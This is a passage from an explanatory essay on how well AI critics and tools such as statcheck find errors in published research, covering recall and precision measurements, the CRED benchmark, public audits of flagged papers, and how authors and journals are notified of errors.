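A recall of 71% would be very good for a peer reviewer, though poor for a calculator. The BMJ trial described earlier allows a direct comparison between language models and human reviewers, because 607 people had already reviewed its test papers. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same test to 15 language models and posted the study in October 2026 on medRxiv, a server for medical papers awaiting review.

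*Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that the models found 53% to 99% of the errors, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 94% and GPT-6 Luna at 86%. It gives a figure of about 27% for the human reviewers, but their averages in the original trial are slightly higher, at 29% to 33% of the major errors. The models took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per manuscript, while Aczel and colleagues estimate that a human review takes about six hours.

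The 99% and the 27% were measured on different sets of papers. Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* reports that the models scored between 53% and 96% on the manuscripts that people had also reviewed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the 96%, and reached 99% only on a second set of randomised trials published in 2026. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 96% against 27%, which is still a very large gap.

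Rust's team added the newer trials because models might have learned about the old test papers during training. If the high scores had come from memorization, recall should have been lower on the new trials, but Opus 5.5's was slightly higher. However, the new trials contained the same 14 types of error as the old ones, so a model good at those types would do well on both sets and might still miss other types.

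Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Both judges and the winning model come from Anthropic, and a judge might more readily accept an error described in a familiar way. The fixed key reduces this risk, and even the weakest model scored 53%, about twice the human figure.

The human figure understates what a journal can achieve, because it describes one reviewer and journals usually use two or three. If three reviewers each had an independent 27% chance of catching an error, together they would catch 61% of errors. The real figure would be lower, since reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. The reviewers also didn't know that the papers contained planted errors, and they had to judge more than correctness. The Claude Code results show that a model can also miss many more errors when asked for a general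 review.

Comparing a critic with a reviewer on ordinary manuscripts avoids the artificial errors but can't give a true recall figure, because it doesn't count errors that both miss. Suppose the reviewer finds five confirmed errors in a paper and the critic finds eight, with three in common. The paper has at least ten errors, so the critic missed at least two. The critic found three of the reviewer's five errors, which would suggest a recall of 60% if their findings were independent. They probably aren't, because some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, so 60% is likely too high.

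Most such comparisons measure the quality of the reviews and don't attempt this calculation. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two recent studies with opposing results. Human reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. A review can be detailed, useful and well written and still miss the error that invalidates the paper, though editors may reasonably care more about such qualities than about recall.

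### The CRED benchmark

The other 99% comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) wanted to check 1,000 AI-written papers on the effects of public policies. They first built a test to find out which AI critics they could trust to do this.

The test is based on a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists the types of error that a policy paper could contain. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give the example of a paper that claims to use US Census Bureau data, analyse them with a particular kind of regression, and find an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of .02. Each of these claims is either true or false. The codebook gives every critic the same definition of an error, and the score is the share of known errors that the critic detects.

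The main results come from papers with a single known error each, on which the team has tested 80 configurations (combinations of a model and its settings). The first reasoning models missed about 70% of the errors. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models missed one in six. In July 2026 an OpenAI model, Codex 5.6 Sol, missed 1%, a recall of 99%.

Costs fell even faster. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of mostly open models were especially good value, which fits Litvak's finding that different models miss different errors. A journal could now afford to run several critics on every submission.

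Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not consider the problem solved. They tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors and found that recall falls when a paper has more than one error. This may be because a critic stops looking once it has found something serious, or because one error makes another harder to recognise. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that a blatant error drew attention away from subtler ones in the same altered copy. But all their altered copies contained four errors, so they couldn't compare them with copies containing only one.

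This matters because real papers often have several mistakes. If a paper has six errors and the critic has a 99% chance of catching each, it will miss at least one about 6% of the time. That rises to 47% if the chance of catching each error is 90%. An author who wants to fix everything before submitting needs to know the critic's recall on papers with many errors, but the 99% figure is for papers with one.

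The critics' confidence scores are also unreliable. A well-calibrated critic would be right about 90% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, and a journal could then send only the doubtful cases to human reviewers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too poorly calibrated for deciding when human review is unnecessary. An editor therefore can't tell from high average recall which papers the critic has failed on.

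The team tested repeatability on ten configurations and, in a separate test of precision, had an expert judge the critic's findings. The precision test used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, because it had the highest recall when the team chose it. The 99% recall and the precision results therefore come from different models. A newer model might have gained recall partly by flagging more, which could make its precision lower than its predecessor's. In Litvak's test, the systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments.

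### How far the 99% figures carry over

Both 99% figures measure recall on the codebook's fixed list of error types. Recall on all errors also depends on how many of them the list covers, just as statcheck's recall over a whole paper depends on how many results it can read. If 70% of the serious errors in real policy papers were of types in the codebook, a critic that found 99% of those and no others would have an overall recall of 69%. A language model can also find errors outside the list, so its overall recall might be higher, but the test would not measure this. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott say that the codebook does not cover every possible error, and they expect to revise it.

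The mix of errors also matters. Litvak planted the same number in each category, although some kinds must be more common than others in real papers. To correct for this, Litvak considers running the best critics on a sample of real papers, counting the errors of each type, and adjusting for the share that critics usually miss. If critics catch 10% of a type and find five examples, the sample probably contains about 50. But this fails for types that critics never catch, because a count of zero can't be scaled up. The seven deletions that every system missed show that such errors exist.

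Planted errors may also be easier to catch because they can conflict with the rest of the paper. A person or model that plants an error changes one passage and usually leaves the rest alone. When an author makes a mistake early in a project, the later calculations, tables and conclusions often follow from it and agree with one another. For example, the misread intake formula in the black-plastic study produced no contradiction within the paper.

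The share of errors a model finds can vary widely with the choice of test. With its detailed or high-reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the planted errors in astrophysics, 71% in psychology and 81% in machine learning. Better models certainly account for some of the rise to 99% in economics and medicine, since CRED's figures come from one benchmark, on which older models scored far lower. But a newer model could score 99% on that benchmark and considerably less on Litvak's deletions or on the errors that mathematicians later corrected.

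This difference determines whether an editor can rely on the absence of a flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, of which 600 have a major error, suppose the critic still wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If it catches 99% of the faulty papers, only 6 of the 366 unflagged papers are faulty, or about 2%. If it catches 60%, roughly the recall of the proof checkers on real errors, 240 of the 600 unflagged papers are faulty, or 40%.

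The models that score 99% could be tested on papers corrected after the models' training ended, which would help show which case is closer to the truth. The test would need corrections from several fields, including cases where authors had left something out, and people to check the flags that matched no known error.

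## Measuring how many of a critic's flags are wrong

In November 2026 the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The same model caught 96% of the errors in the BMJ's old test papers, but we can infer little from that high recall about how many of the 872 flags are right.

### The astrophysics audit

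Handmer's post described an index of about 150,000 papers, an audit of 50,000 and "nearly 1000 major errors", most of them still uncorrected. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, objected that these figures come from very different checks. Handmer's project screened 50,269 papers for superficial signs of trouble, such as paper-mill phrasing, leftover chatbot text, copied passages, retractions and forgotten "TODO" notes, and found very little wrong. The major errors, 872 in all, came from 659 papers that Claude examined closely, made up of the 200 most cited and 459 added later. That is 1.3 major errors per closely examined paper, a much more serious charge than the one per 58 papers that results from dividing by 50,269, and it is made against some of the best-known work in the field.

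Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked his colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, about the flags. Torrey looked at a few on papers he already knew.

The first flag on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues. Heavier galaxies contain a larger proportion of metals, the astronomers' term for elements heavier than helium, and the paper used simulations to study how this relation has changed over time. Astronomers estimate a distant galaxy's metal content from the brightness of particular colours in its light, using a conversion formula called a calibration, and different calibrations can give different answers for the same galaxy. Claude objected that the simulations matched the observed change only because the comparison mixed calibrations for galaxies from different periods. If true, this would be a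 real problem, because a switch of formula could look like a change in the galaxies.

Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations match the observations, but he considered the claim backed by evidence and therefore not an error. He found Claude's suggested correction barely readable. The correction also relied heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because each calibration is known to be uncertain. Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that criticise Ma and colleagues' claim, so he had no obvious motive to defend it. He wrote that the claim was not an error, "let alone a moderate one", which suggests that Claude graded the flag as moderate even though the headline counts it as major.

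The fourth flag, which Durrett also discusses, is closer to mathematics. It concerns a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on representing exploding stars in galaxy simulations. An explosion pushes gas outwards in all directions, and the pushes should cancel out. The paper presents a method for sharing the momentum among neighbouring parcels of gas. The method includes an extra boost to represent motion too small for the simulation to follow. Claude objected that applying this boost to each parcel separately breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims.

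Suppose two parcels on opposite sides of the star receive momentum of +1 and −1, for a total of zero. If the boost multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2, the total becomes 3 − 2 = 1, so momentum is not conserved. But this is an error in the paper only if the boosts can be unequal, nothing later in the method compensates for the difference, and the paper claims that momentum is exactly conserved after the boost. Checking this requires following the paper's equations, which someone who builds such simulations can do much faster than an outsider.

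Durrett concludes that a lot of the 872 errors are the AI's own, and that experts could spot them quickly. The evidence for "a lot" is thin, because Torrey checked only a few flags and picked familiar ones. Even if 70% of the list were correct, two flags drawn at random would both be wrong 9% of the time. The recheck can't show whether 10% or 90% of the list is wrong, but it does show that the first entry flags a defensible claim as an error, which is a bad sign about any checking done before the announcement. Handmer's site numbers the flags, so an independent team could draw a random sample from it.

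### YesNoError's public list

YesNoError had published unchecked flags on a larger scale the year before. According to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), it analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months and named those with apparent flaws on its website, though people had yet to verify many of the flags. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said it planned to eventually have people check the flags in large numbers. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* notes that some researchers worried about false positives and damage to reputations.

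According to heise online, the tool runs several agents on a paper at once, each trained on artificial data to find a particular kind of error. The agents are built on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and the language model combines their findings. Each added agent is another chance for a false flag. If five agents each wrongly flagged 5% of sound papers, independently, about 23% of sound papers would receive at least one false flag. The combining step may remove some of these, but people would have to check the flags to find out how many.

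*AI Checks Professors Work* (Arnold, 2025) quotes Nature as reporting that YesNoError had "quantified the false positives in only around 100 mathematical errors". That is a reasonable number for a first estimate, but mathematical errors are among the easiest to confirm, and the tool also looks for faulty methods, misquoted facts and wrong references. A low false-positive rate for mathematical errors would be little guide to the rate for objections to a study's control group.

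YesNoError has a cryptocurrency, and a venture that depends on a currency's price may benefit from announcing large numbers quickly. Its flags could still be right, but the venture is a poor judge of them, which is another reason to want an outside check.

Steve Newman of the Black Spatula Project told Nature that finding experts to check flags was his project's biggest bottleneck. YesNoError proposed paying experts to do this through ResearchHub, a platform that rewards reviewing and other research work in its own cryptocurrency. Payment could bring in more experts, but it would need rules. Experts who earn more for confirming an error than for rejecting a flag will confirm too many, and those paid a flat fee per flag have a reason to hurry.

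### "Clear errors" in nearly every article

A critic's instructions can also cause false flags. In April 2026, Thelwall gave three language models the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight MDPI journals (*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, 2026). Thelwall asked the models whether each article contained "any clear errors in the design or application of its research methods" and told them to leave out potential errors they were unsure about. A model that answered yes had to describe the errors and quote the passage containing them.

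All three models returned "yes" for most articles. The table shows each model's share of yes answers, counting only the articles for which it returned a clear yes or no.

| Model | Clear answers | Yes, all journals | Yes, *Humanities* | Yes, *Sustainability* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33,879 | 99% | 97% | over 99% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33,921 | 89% | 58% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 25,916 | 80% | 58% | 86% |

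GPT-OSS flagged clear errors in at least 90% of articles in five of the eight journals. The results varied much more by model than by journal, the reverse of what one would expect if they depended mainly on the articles. In *Humanities*, Gemma flagged 1,174 of the 1,217 articles and GPT-OSS flagged 702, so the two disagreed on more than a third of them.

A checker that flags every article has a precision equal to the base rate. If 30% of articles contain a clear error, 30% of its flags are right, and an editor learns nothing from them. Gemma came very close to flagging every article.

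Thelwall checked some of the claims by hand in 30 articles. Some claims were wrong. Others correctly identified minor errors, such as "increasing" in place of "decreasing", or a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but so complex that he couldn't be sure. He doesn't say how many fell into each of the first two groups, so the check gives no precision figure. He had asked for clear errors in research methods, and a missing decimal point isn't one, so even some of the correct claims were wrong answers to his question.

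The question probably produced some of the flags. A language model writes whatever best fits the request, and a form with spaces to describe and quote an error is easier to complete if there is an error. The model can nearly always find something, because almost any study could have had a larger sample, a better comparison group or a fuller account of its limits. The word "clear" doesn't exclude these complaints, and Thelwall's instruction to omit doubtful ones evidently didn't either.

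When Thelwall asked the models whether the journal had retracted the same articles, they falsely claimed a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 clear answers (0.1%), so they were not simply agreeing with whatever he asked. Retraction is a yes-or-no fact, and a retracted article often has "retracted" in its title, whereas whether an article contains a "clear error" depends partly on the standards applied.

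Thelwall did not try a neutral wording, so his results can't show whether the question or the model's low standards produced the answers. Researchers could separate the two by asking a model to find the errors in a paper half the time, and asking whether the paper's methods were sound and why the other half. If the model listed errors when asked the first question but called the same paper sound when asked the second, its answers would depend on the wording. Researchers could also run both prompts on papers that specialists had already examined closely and found sound.

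Thelwall's three models are older, downloadable ones, and a current critic may be more selective. But the problem affects newer systems too. Detailed instructions more than doubled Claude Code's recall on planted errors, but they may also have led it to raise more false flags, which that test did not count. To compare two prompts fairly, researchers need the recall and precision of each.

### Drawing a sample of flags

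To measure precision, researchers should draw flags at random from the full list the announcement covers. A sample of papers the judge happens to know, like Torrey's, may contain more or fewer mistakes than the rest. A sample of the most striking flags will probably make the critic look better than it is. Random sampling would also have helped the developers of the paper-mill classifier, who could estimate its share of false flags only by assuming how many papers come from mills.

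If the judges find that a proportion *p* of *n* flags are correct, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 80 of 100 sampled flags are correct, the margin is 8 percentage points, so the precision of the full list is probably between 72% and 88%. Checking 400 flags would cut the margin to 4 points. The length of the full list hardly matters if it is much longer than the sample, so a few hundred judgements would be enough for YesNoError's thousands of papers. If one paper contributes several flags, they may all rest on the same misreading, and the true margin will be wider than the formula gives.

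*One note in three* (2026) measured a checking panel's precision on a small medical sample. The study looked for errors in notes that AI programs had written about doctors' consultations, and the panel upheld 618 suspected errors. The study's physician author then judged 21 of these, drawn at random and mixed with nine decoys, without knowing which were which. The decoys were suspected errors that the panel had rejected even though it rated them important, so they did not stand out. The physician accepted 20 of the 21, a precision of 95%.

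The 95% range for that result, from a formula better suited to small samples, is 77% to 99%, so the list of 618 could contain about 478 to 613 real errors. More judgements would narrow the range. They wouldn't fix the other weakness, that one of the people responsible for the list graded it. The decoys reduce this problem, because a judge who wanted to approve everything would have approved them too.

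### Who should judge

The people who judge a critic's flags should have no stake in the critic. Bianchi and colleagues, however, judged their own checker's flags. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's precision test was more independent because it used an expert adjudicator, Bente Presse, who is not an author of the study. But they name only one adjudicator, and one person's verdicts can't show how often another expert would have disagreed.

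The judges should also work in the flagged paper's own subfield. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, shows how much specialists can change a result. Researchers had tested language models on six sets of physics problems and published low scores. Academics and graduate researchers with expertise in each area of physics then rechecked the problems, the official solutions and the models' answers. In most of the audited cases originally marked wrong, the official solution was wrong, the grader had made a mistake, or the question was ambiguous.

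Marking an answer wrong is much like flagging an error in a paper. After the experts corrected the tests, the average score of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one set and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another, so the share of answers marked wrong on the first set fell from 53% to 21%. Part of that fall may come from dropping questions the experts could not repair, since the new scores cover only the questions they kept. A non-specialist will probably find flags on research papers harder to judge, because they often lack the definite final answer that all these problems had.

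The paper's authors may know things that no outside expert does, such as an adjustment described in an appendix or a choice that everyone in their laboratory takes for granted. They also have an interest in defending their work. Judges can allow for both by giving one verdict before reading the authors' reply and another after. If many verdicts change, the critic probably lacks information that the authors have, and its designers could try to supply it. Judges should not treat silence as an admission of error, because authors may have moved, died or missed the message.

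### When the judges disagree

Even suitable judges may disagree, and a single precision figure can hide their disagreement. *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), from a neighbouring field, reports such disagreement in unusual detail. Its checker compares software with a written description of what the software should do and flags mismatches. Five reviewers examined 24 of the flags. A majority judged 15 genuine and seven false, and the other two were tied because some reviewers abstained. Precision is 68% if the ties are left out, 63% if they count as false and 71% if they count as genuine.

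All five reviewers gave a verdict on 18 of the flags, and they were unanimous on only six. Any two of them agreed 61% of the time, which sounds respectable but is little better than chance. About two thirds of the votes were for "genuine", and reviewers who voted at random in those proportions would agree about 55% of the time. A measure called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

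(0.61 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.13.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.13, so a different panel of five could easily have produced a different precision figure.

The reviewers disagreed mostly about certain kinds of flag. Seven flags concerned definite matters, such as what a record contains or which fields a user can edit, and 34 of the 35 votes on them were for "genuine". Ten others concerned screens and navigation, and they drew 24 votes each way and two abstentions. The checker seems reliable on the first kind. On the second, the reviewers may have had no shared idea of what counts as a mismatch, and collecting more votes would not have changed that. The first astrophysics flag may be similar, since a specialist who insisted on a single calibration might have agreed with Claude.

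A team that reports only the majority verdict therefore loses useful information. It should publish the individual votes, or at least a measure of agreement, and separate the flags that nearly all judges agree on from those that divide them.

### How the definition of error changes the total

Judges should first decide whether a flag is correct, and only then grade how serious the error is, without seeing the critic's own grade. Otherwise, one judge may reject a correct flag because the error is trivial, while another accepts it. The count of rejected flags then mixes wrong flags with trivial ones.

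Measured precision can depend heavily on how serious a mistake must be to count as an error. In Bianchi and colleagues' audit, precision falls from 83% to 27% if only mistakes that people considered substantive count. Precision on SPOT is lower still, at 6%, partly because that test counted only errors that had led to a correction or retraction.

An invented example shows how much the headline figure can vary. A critic produces 1,000 flags, and judges examine a random sample of 200. They find that 60 are false and 60 are contested, meaning that qualified people disagree about them. Of the rest, 40 identify typos or similar slips, 32 identify errors that change a result but not the conclusion, and 8 identify errors that overturn a conclusion.

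| What counts as an error | Flags in the sample | Estimated errors in the full list |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned conclusions only | 8 | 40 |
| Plus other changed results | 40 | 200 |
| Plus typos and slips | 80 | 400 |
| Plus contested judgements | 140 | 700 |

From the same verdicts, the critic's makers could announce 700 errors and a sceptic could count only 40. The bottom row is the hardest to defend, because it counts a disagreement among experts as an error. The top row gives the number most readers want, but it is also the least certain. With eight such flags in a sample of 200, the full list could plausibly contain anywhere from about 20 to 77 overturned conclusions. A team that wants to announce how many conclusions fail should have experts judge every flag the critic marks as that serious, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many such errors the critic graded too low.

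## Telling authors and journals about flagged errors

In 2016, Chris Hartgerink, then a doctoral student at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, published statcheck's flags unchecked, leaving the papers' authors and other readers to judge them. He had originally wanted the data as a baseline for research on anomalous results. *688,112 statistical results* describes how he searched 167,318 articles from four publishers and extracted test results from 50,845 of them. Two other large publishers, Wiley and Elsevier, blocked the search.

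### Fifty thousand reports on PubPeer

From late August 2016, Hartgerink posted a report on each of these articles to PubPeer, even when statcheck had found no errors, and the authors received an email alert. The reports followed a template that gave the statcheck version, the date of the scan and the kinds of test the program could read. In one case preserved by Altmetric, a service that tracks online discussion of papers, statcheck correctly flagged errors that the article, which was about misreported p-values, had printed as examples.

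Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, received alerts about two of her papers. In Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, she said it was irritating to get an email about a comment stating that her paper contained no errors. The report on the other paper listed two supposedly incorrect results. Bishop agreed that the paper needed fixing because one of the degrees of freedom was missing, but the p-values appeared to be right given the sample size.

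Bishop said she would accept the project if the automated check was right 99% of the time, but would be "really unhappy" at 90%, because many people would waste time checking their papers. The developers' overall accuracy of at least 96% is closer to her higher figure, but about four in ten flags in the hand-checked articles were false. If the rates from the eight-journal audit applied to Hartgerink's reports, they contained about 67,000 flags, about 27,000 of them false. At ten minutes per flag, authors would have needed about 11,000 hours to check them all, including 4,500 hours on false ones. This is a rough estimate, and many authors probably ignored the email.

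Hartgerink defended the reports on error-free papers by arguing that people who comment publicly on published work too often only question it, and should also endorse what is sound. That is a reasonable aim, but statcheck skips about 40% of results, so a report of no errors covers less of the paper than it seems to. One reader commented under Retraction Watch's article that if every paper gets a comment, people will soon ignore the comments.

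In its statement *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (2016), the German Psychological Society objected that Hartgerink had screened the articles without the authors' knowledge, that the authors could not verify the results, and that they had no chance to comment before the reports appeared. The society wanted authors to be able to check and answer a flag before anyone made it public. It also wanted incorrect flags removed at once, and pointed out that removing an entry from PubPeer is difficult.

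Hartgerink answered two days after statcheck's developers did, in a letter also titled *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*. He wrote that authors are in the best position to verify a flag because they have the raw data, which is a good answer to the second objection. On the third, he could say only that authors were free to comment once a report was public. He gave the example of a team that checked its report and found it had misreported the degrees of freedom and made a typing error. One of the authors called the report a "great service". He didn't say how many other authors replied or corrected anything.

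Hartgerink did change the project in response to errors in the program. Some authors had written on PubPeer that their papers did not contain the flagged mistakes, and statcheck turned out to be at fault. He began rescanning all the articles with a newer version and planned to post new reports where the old ones were wrong. He described a bug that made statcheck misread results labelled "t2" as chi-square, which affected 151 of the 50,845 articles. In his letter he offered no fix for the flagging of correctly adjusted p-values, which Thomas Schmidt complained about and which probably caused many more false positives. Posting new reports also did not meet the society's demand that the false ones be removed.

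A small trial run would probably have caught the "t2" bug. A reader with experience of such tools, commenting on Retraction Watch's article, suggested checking 1,000 articles first, then four times as many, and so on, because larger samples reveal rarer bugs. The bug affected about 0.3% of articles, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one affected article, and would have included about three on average. Checking those 1,000 reports by hand could have revealed the problem before the other 49,000 went out.

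### "Self-appointed data police"

While authors were still receiving these emails, psychologists were arguing about public criticism in general. In September 2016, people began sharing a draft column by Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science (APS), on Facebook and Twitter. Discover's *Terrorist Fiske jab on destructo criticism* quotes her complaint that "self-appointed data police" were attacking researchers so fiercely and so often that their critiques resembled a denial-of-service attack, which crashes a website by flooding it with traffic. She also used the phrase "methodological terrorism". The APS's *Draft of Observer Column Sparks Strong Social Media Response* reports that many people criticised Fiske for the draft. The final version appeared as Fiske's *Presidential Column*, with an introduction in which the APS president, Susan Goldin-Meadow,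 wrote that the column was not an attack on open science.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who often criticises published studies on his blog, replied in *What has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016). He argued that the replication crisis, in which many well-known findings could not be reproduced, had changed psychology so much that the change could feel catastrophic to people who had built their careers before it.

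Fiske was writing about bloggers and other online critics. Her complaint about fierceness doesn't apply to automated reports. Statcheck's developers saw value in discussing inconsistencies in "an impersonal and factual manner", and a template that lists recomputed p-values does this better than most people would. But her complaint about volume applies much more strongly to software, because no blogger could post 50,000 critiques in a few weeks.

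### Checking before publication

Authors can avoid most of this trouble by running the check before submitting a paper. They still have the data at hand, and nobody else sees a false flag. Nuijten wrote in 2018 that users had downloaded the statcheck package more than 8,000 times and visited the web version more than 23,000 times.

Some journals run statcheck before publication. *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* use it during peer review. PsychOpen, which publishes psychology journals, has run it on every accepted research article since the beginning of 2017 and asks authors to correct all inconsistencies before publication. The total number of journals that use statcheck is unknown. In *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, an interview published by the Association for Psychological Science, Nuijten says she keeps no list and that editors who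 start using the program usually don't tell her.

Nuijten and Wicherts tested whether using statcheck in peer review works by comparing the two journals that use it with two similar journals that don't, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They looked at more than 147,000 test results in more than 7,000 articles, published before and after the first two journals adopted statcheck. The control journals show what might have happened without it. As an invented example, suppose the share of inconsistent results fell from 10% to 4% in the statcheck journals and from 10% to 8% in the controls. Two percentage points of the fall would then be part of a general trend, and the other four might be due to statcheck.

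Inconsistencies and decision errors both fell considerably more steeply in the statcheck journals. Nuijten and Wicherts had registered their analysis in advance, so they could not pick whichever method gave the best result. They call the evidence preliminary. No one assigned statcheck to journals at random, and editors who adopt it may care more about accuracy and introduce other reforms at the same time, such as stricter reporting rules. With only two journals in each group, one new editor could visibly change the results. Authors at the control journals could also use the free program themselves, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

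A steeper fall in inconsistencies also doesn't guarantee that the published numbers are right. In the earlier example, an author reports t(28) = 1.98, p = .04, and statcheck flags the mismatch. The author could correct the p-value to .058. But changing the t-value to 2.15 would also remove the flag, and the result would stay significant. Only the data could show which version is true. An author could also move the result into a table, where statcheck wouldn't read it. There is no evidence that authors do this often, but a comparison that uses statcheck to measure its own effect would count all three responses as improvements.

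A researcher whose papers statcheck had flagged for adjusted p-values commented under Retraction Watch's article that the program penalises papers that make necessary statistical corrections and clears those that omit them. If a journal insisted on a report with no flags, such false flags might also lead an author to drop a correction the study needed. Editors can avoid this by letting authors explain a flag instead of changing the paper.

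### Private letters and slow corrections

A critic who finds an error in a published paper can write to the authors privately, which is more courteous than a public post and spares them embarrassment if the flag is false. But it may achieve nothing. In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, statcheck's developers wrote that contacting authors directly about errors had "not led to any documented corrections", which was one of their reasons for supporting public discussion. They didn't say in the response how many authors they had contacted, and some may have acknowledged an error without publishing a correction.

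Two of the audits described earlier give a better idea of how often authors cooperate. Brown and Heathers received enough data to settle the matter for nine of the 21 papers they asked about (43%). Editors at the American Association for Cancer Research, who asked about duplicated images before accepting a paper, got an explanation for nearly all of the 207 manuscripts they queried. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because explaining an image is easier than finding and sending a dataset. The editors also had more power than Brown and Heathers, because they could hold back a manuscript until its authors answered.

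Authors who reply may also be unrepresentative. Wicherts and two colleagues found in 2011 that psychologists' willingness to share data was related to the quality of their statistical reporting. If careful researchers are more willing to share, a critic who writes to authors privately will hear most often from those least likely to have made a serious mistake.

Correction can be slow even when authors cooperate. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the lead author's help in correcting the PREDIMED paper, but didn't replace it until the year after Carlisle's screening appeared, five years after the original was published. One prominent case is weak evidence of the usual delay, and long lists of unresolved flags don't measure it either. Most of the 872 astrophysics flags had led to no correction when Casey Handmer announced them, but journals can't be blamed for leaving a paper alone if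 the flag on it is wrong.

| Route | Work for authors | Effect on the published record |
|---|---|---|
| Check before submission | A few minutes per flag, with the data at hand | The paper appears with the error fixed, if the author changes the right number |
| Private notice after publication | Finding old files and perhaps writing a correction | None unless the authors and the journal act |
| Public posting | The same work, plus a public reply even when the flag is false | Readers who see the post learn of the flag at once, right or wrong, but the paper stays the same |

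Nuijten says in the APS interview that checking a manuscript in advance saves everyone from "this annoying world of issuing corrections or just leaving the errors in there". That doesn't help with papers already in print. For those, a critic could combine the other two routes by writing to the authors first, giving them a fixed period to reply, and then publishing the flag with any answer. This would have met the German Psychological Society's main demand, and a real error would still have become public if the author didn't reply. But it would have been much harder for 50,000 papers than for 50, because somebody has to read the replies.

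### Lawsuits and anonymous critics

Critics can be sued over what they report. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, told Harvard University that they had evidence of fraud in studies by Francesca Gino, a professor at its business school. They had found it by examining data themselves, without automated screening. Gino sued Harvard and the bloggers for defamation. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reports that a federal judge, Myong Joun, dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024.

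Gino later dropped the bloggers from the suit, and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to Poets&Quants. The bloggers' lawyers asked the court to penalise Gino and her former lawyers for bringing a frivolous case. Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino wins a round in her continuing courtroom drama* (2025) reports that Joun called the defamation claims "weak" but refused the request because the bloggers had not shown that Gino acted in bad faith. Her case against Harvard continued, and Data Colada wrote in July 2026 that the court had scheduled a trial for December, if the case got that far.

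The outcome is only partly reassuring for people who publish automated flags. Joun ruled that Gino was a public figure, so under US defamation law she had to show that her critics knew their statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth. Most scientists are not public figures and would generally need to prove only carelessness. Someone who posted thousands of unchecked flags from a program known to make mistakes might find it hard to deny being careless.

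The wording of a flag matters. "The p-value recomputed from these numbers is .058" is true even if the author had a good reason to report something else. "The authors misreported their result" may be false, and recomputation can't establish a claim about conduct such as "the authors faked their result". PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions* tells commenters to stick to facts, logic and publicly verifiable information, and to be polite and neutral. A rule-based check can easily meet this standard, but an AI critic that writes its own prose would need instructions to keep to what the paper shows.

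Many critics stay anonymous to protect themselves, and institutions don't always know how to treat them. In November 2026, For Better Science's *How AI will end science fraud* published a remark by the ombudsman of a Max Planck Institute in Germany about a pseudonymous critic's exchange with one of the institute's researchers. The ombudsman compared the exchange to one between authors and a journal's referees, except that the critic "has not been appointed by an editor but rather by himself". The comparison implies that the criticism is an ordinary part of science, but the objection that the critic appointed himself resembles Fiske's complaint about self-appointed police. An appointment may affect what a critic is entitled to demand, such as a reply by a certain date or access to raw data, but anyone can check whether two published images are identical.

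Anonymity also depends on other people keeping the secret. Retraction Watch's *Authors respond with ‘a bit like a threat’* (2026) describes a dispute that began in March 2026 with a talk about a new model of the universe said to remove the need for dark matter and dark energy. A journal later revealed a postdoc's identity, and the authors' response was "a bit like a threat". Postdocs are on temporary contracts and often depend on senior researchers for their next job, so exposure can harm them even without a lawsuit.

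### A public record of confirmed errors

A different problem in mathematics is that experts often know about an error but never write it down. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara in Mexico, describes this in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026). Over several months, he used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and he checked and confirmed all five. Some of the flags were counterexamples to stated theorems.

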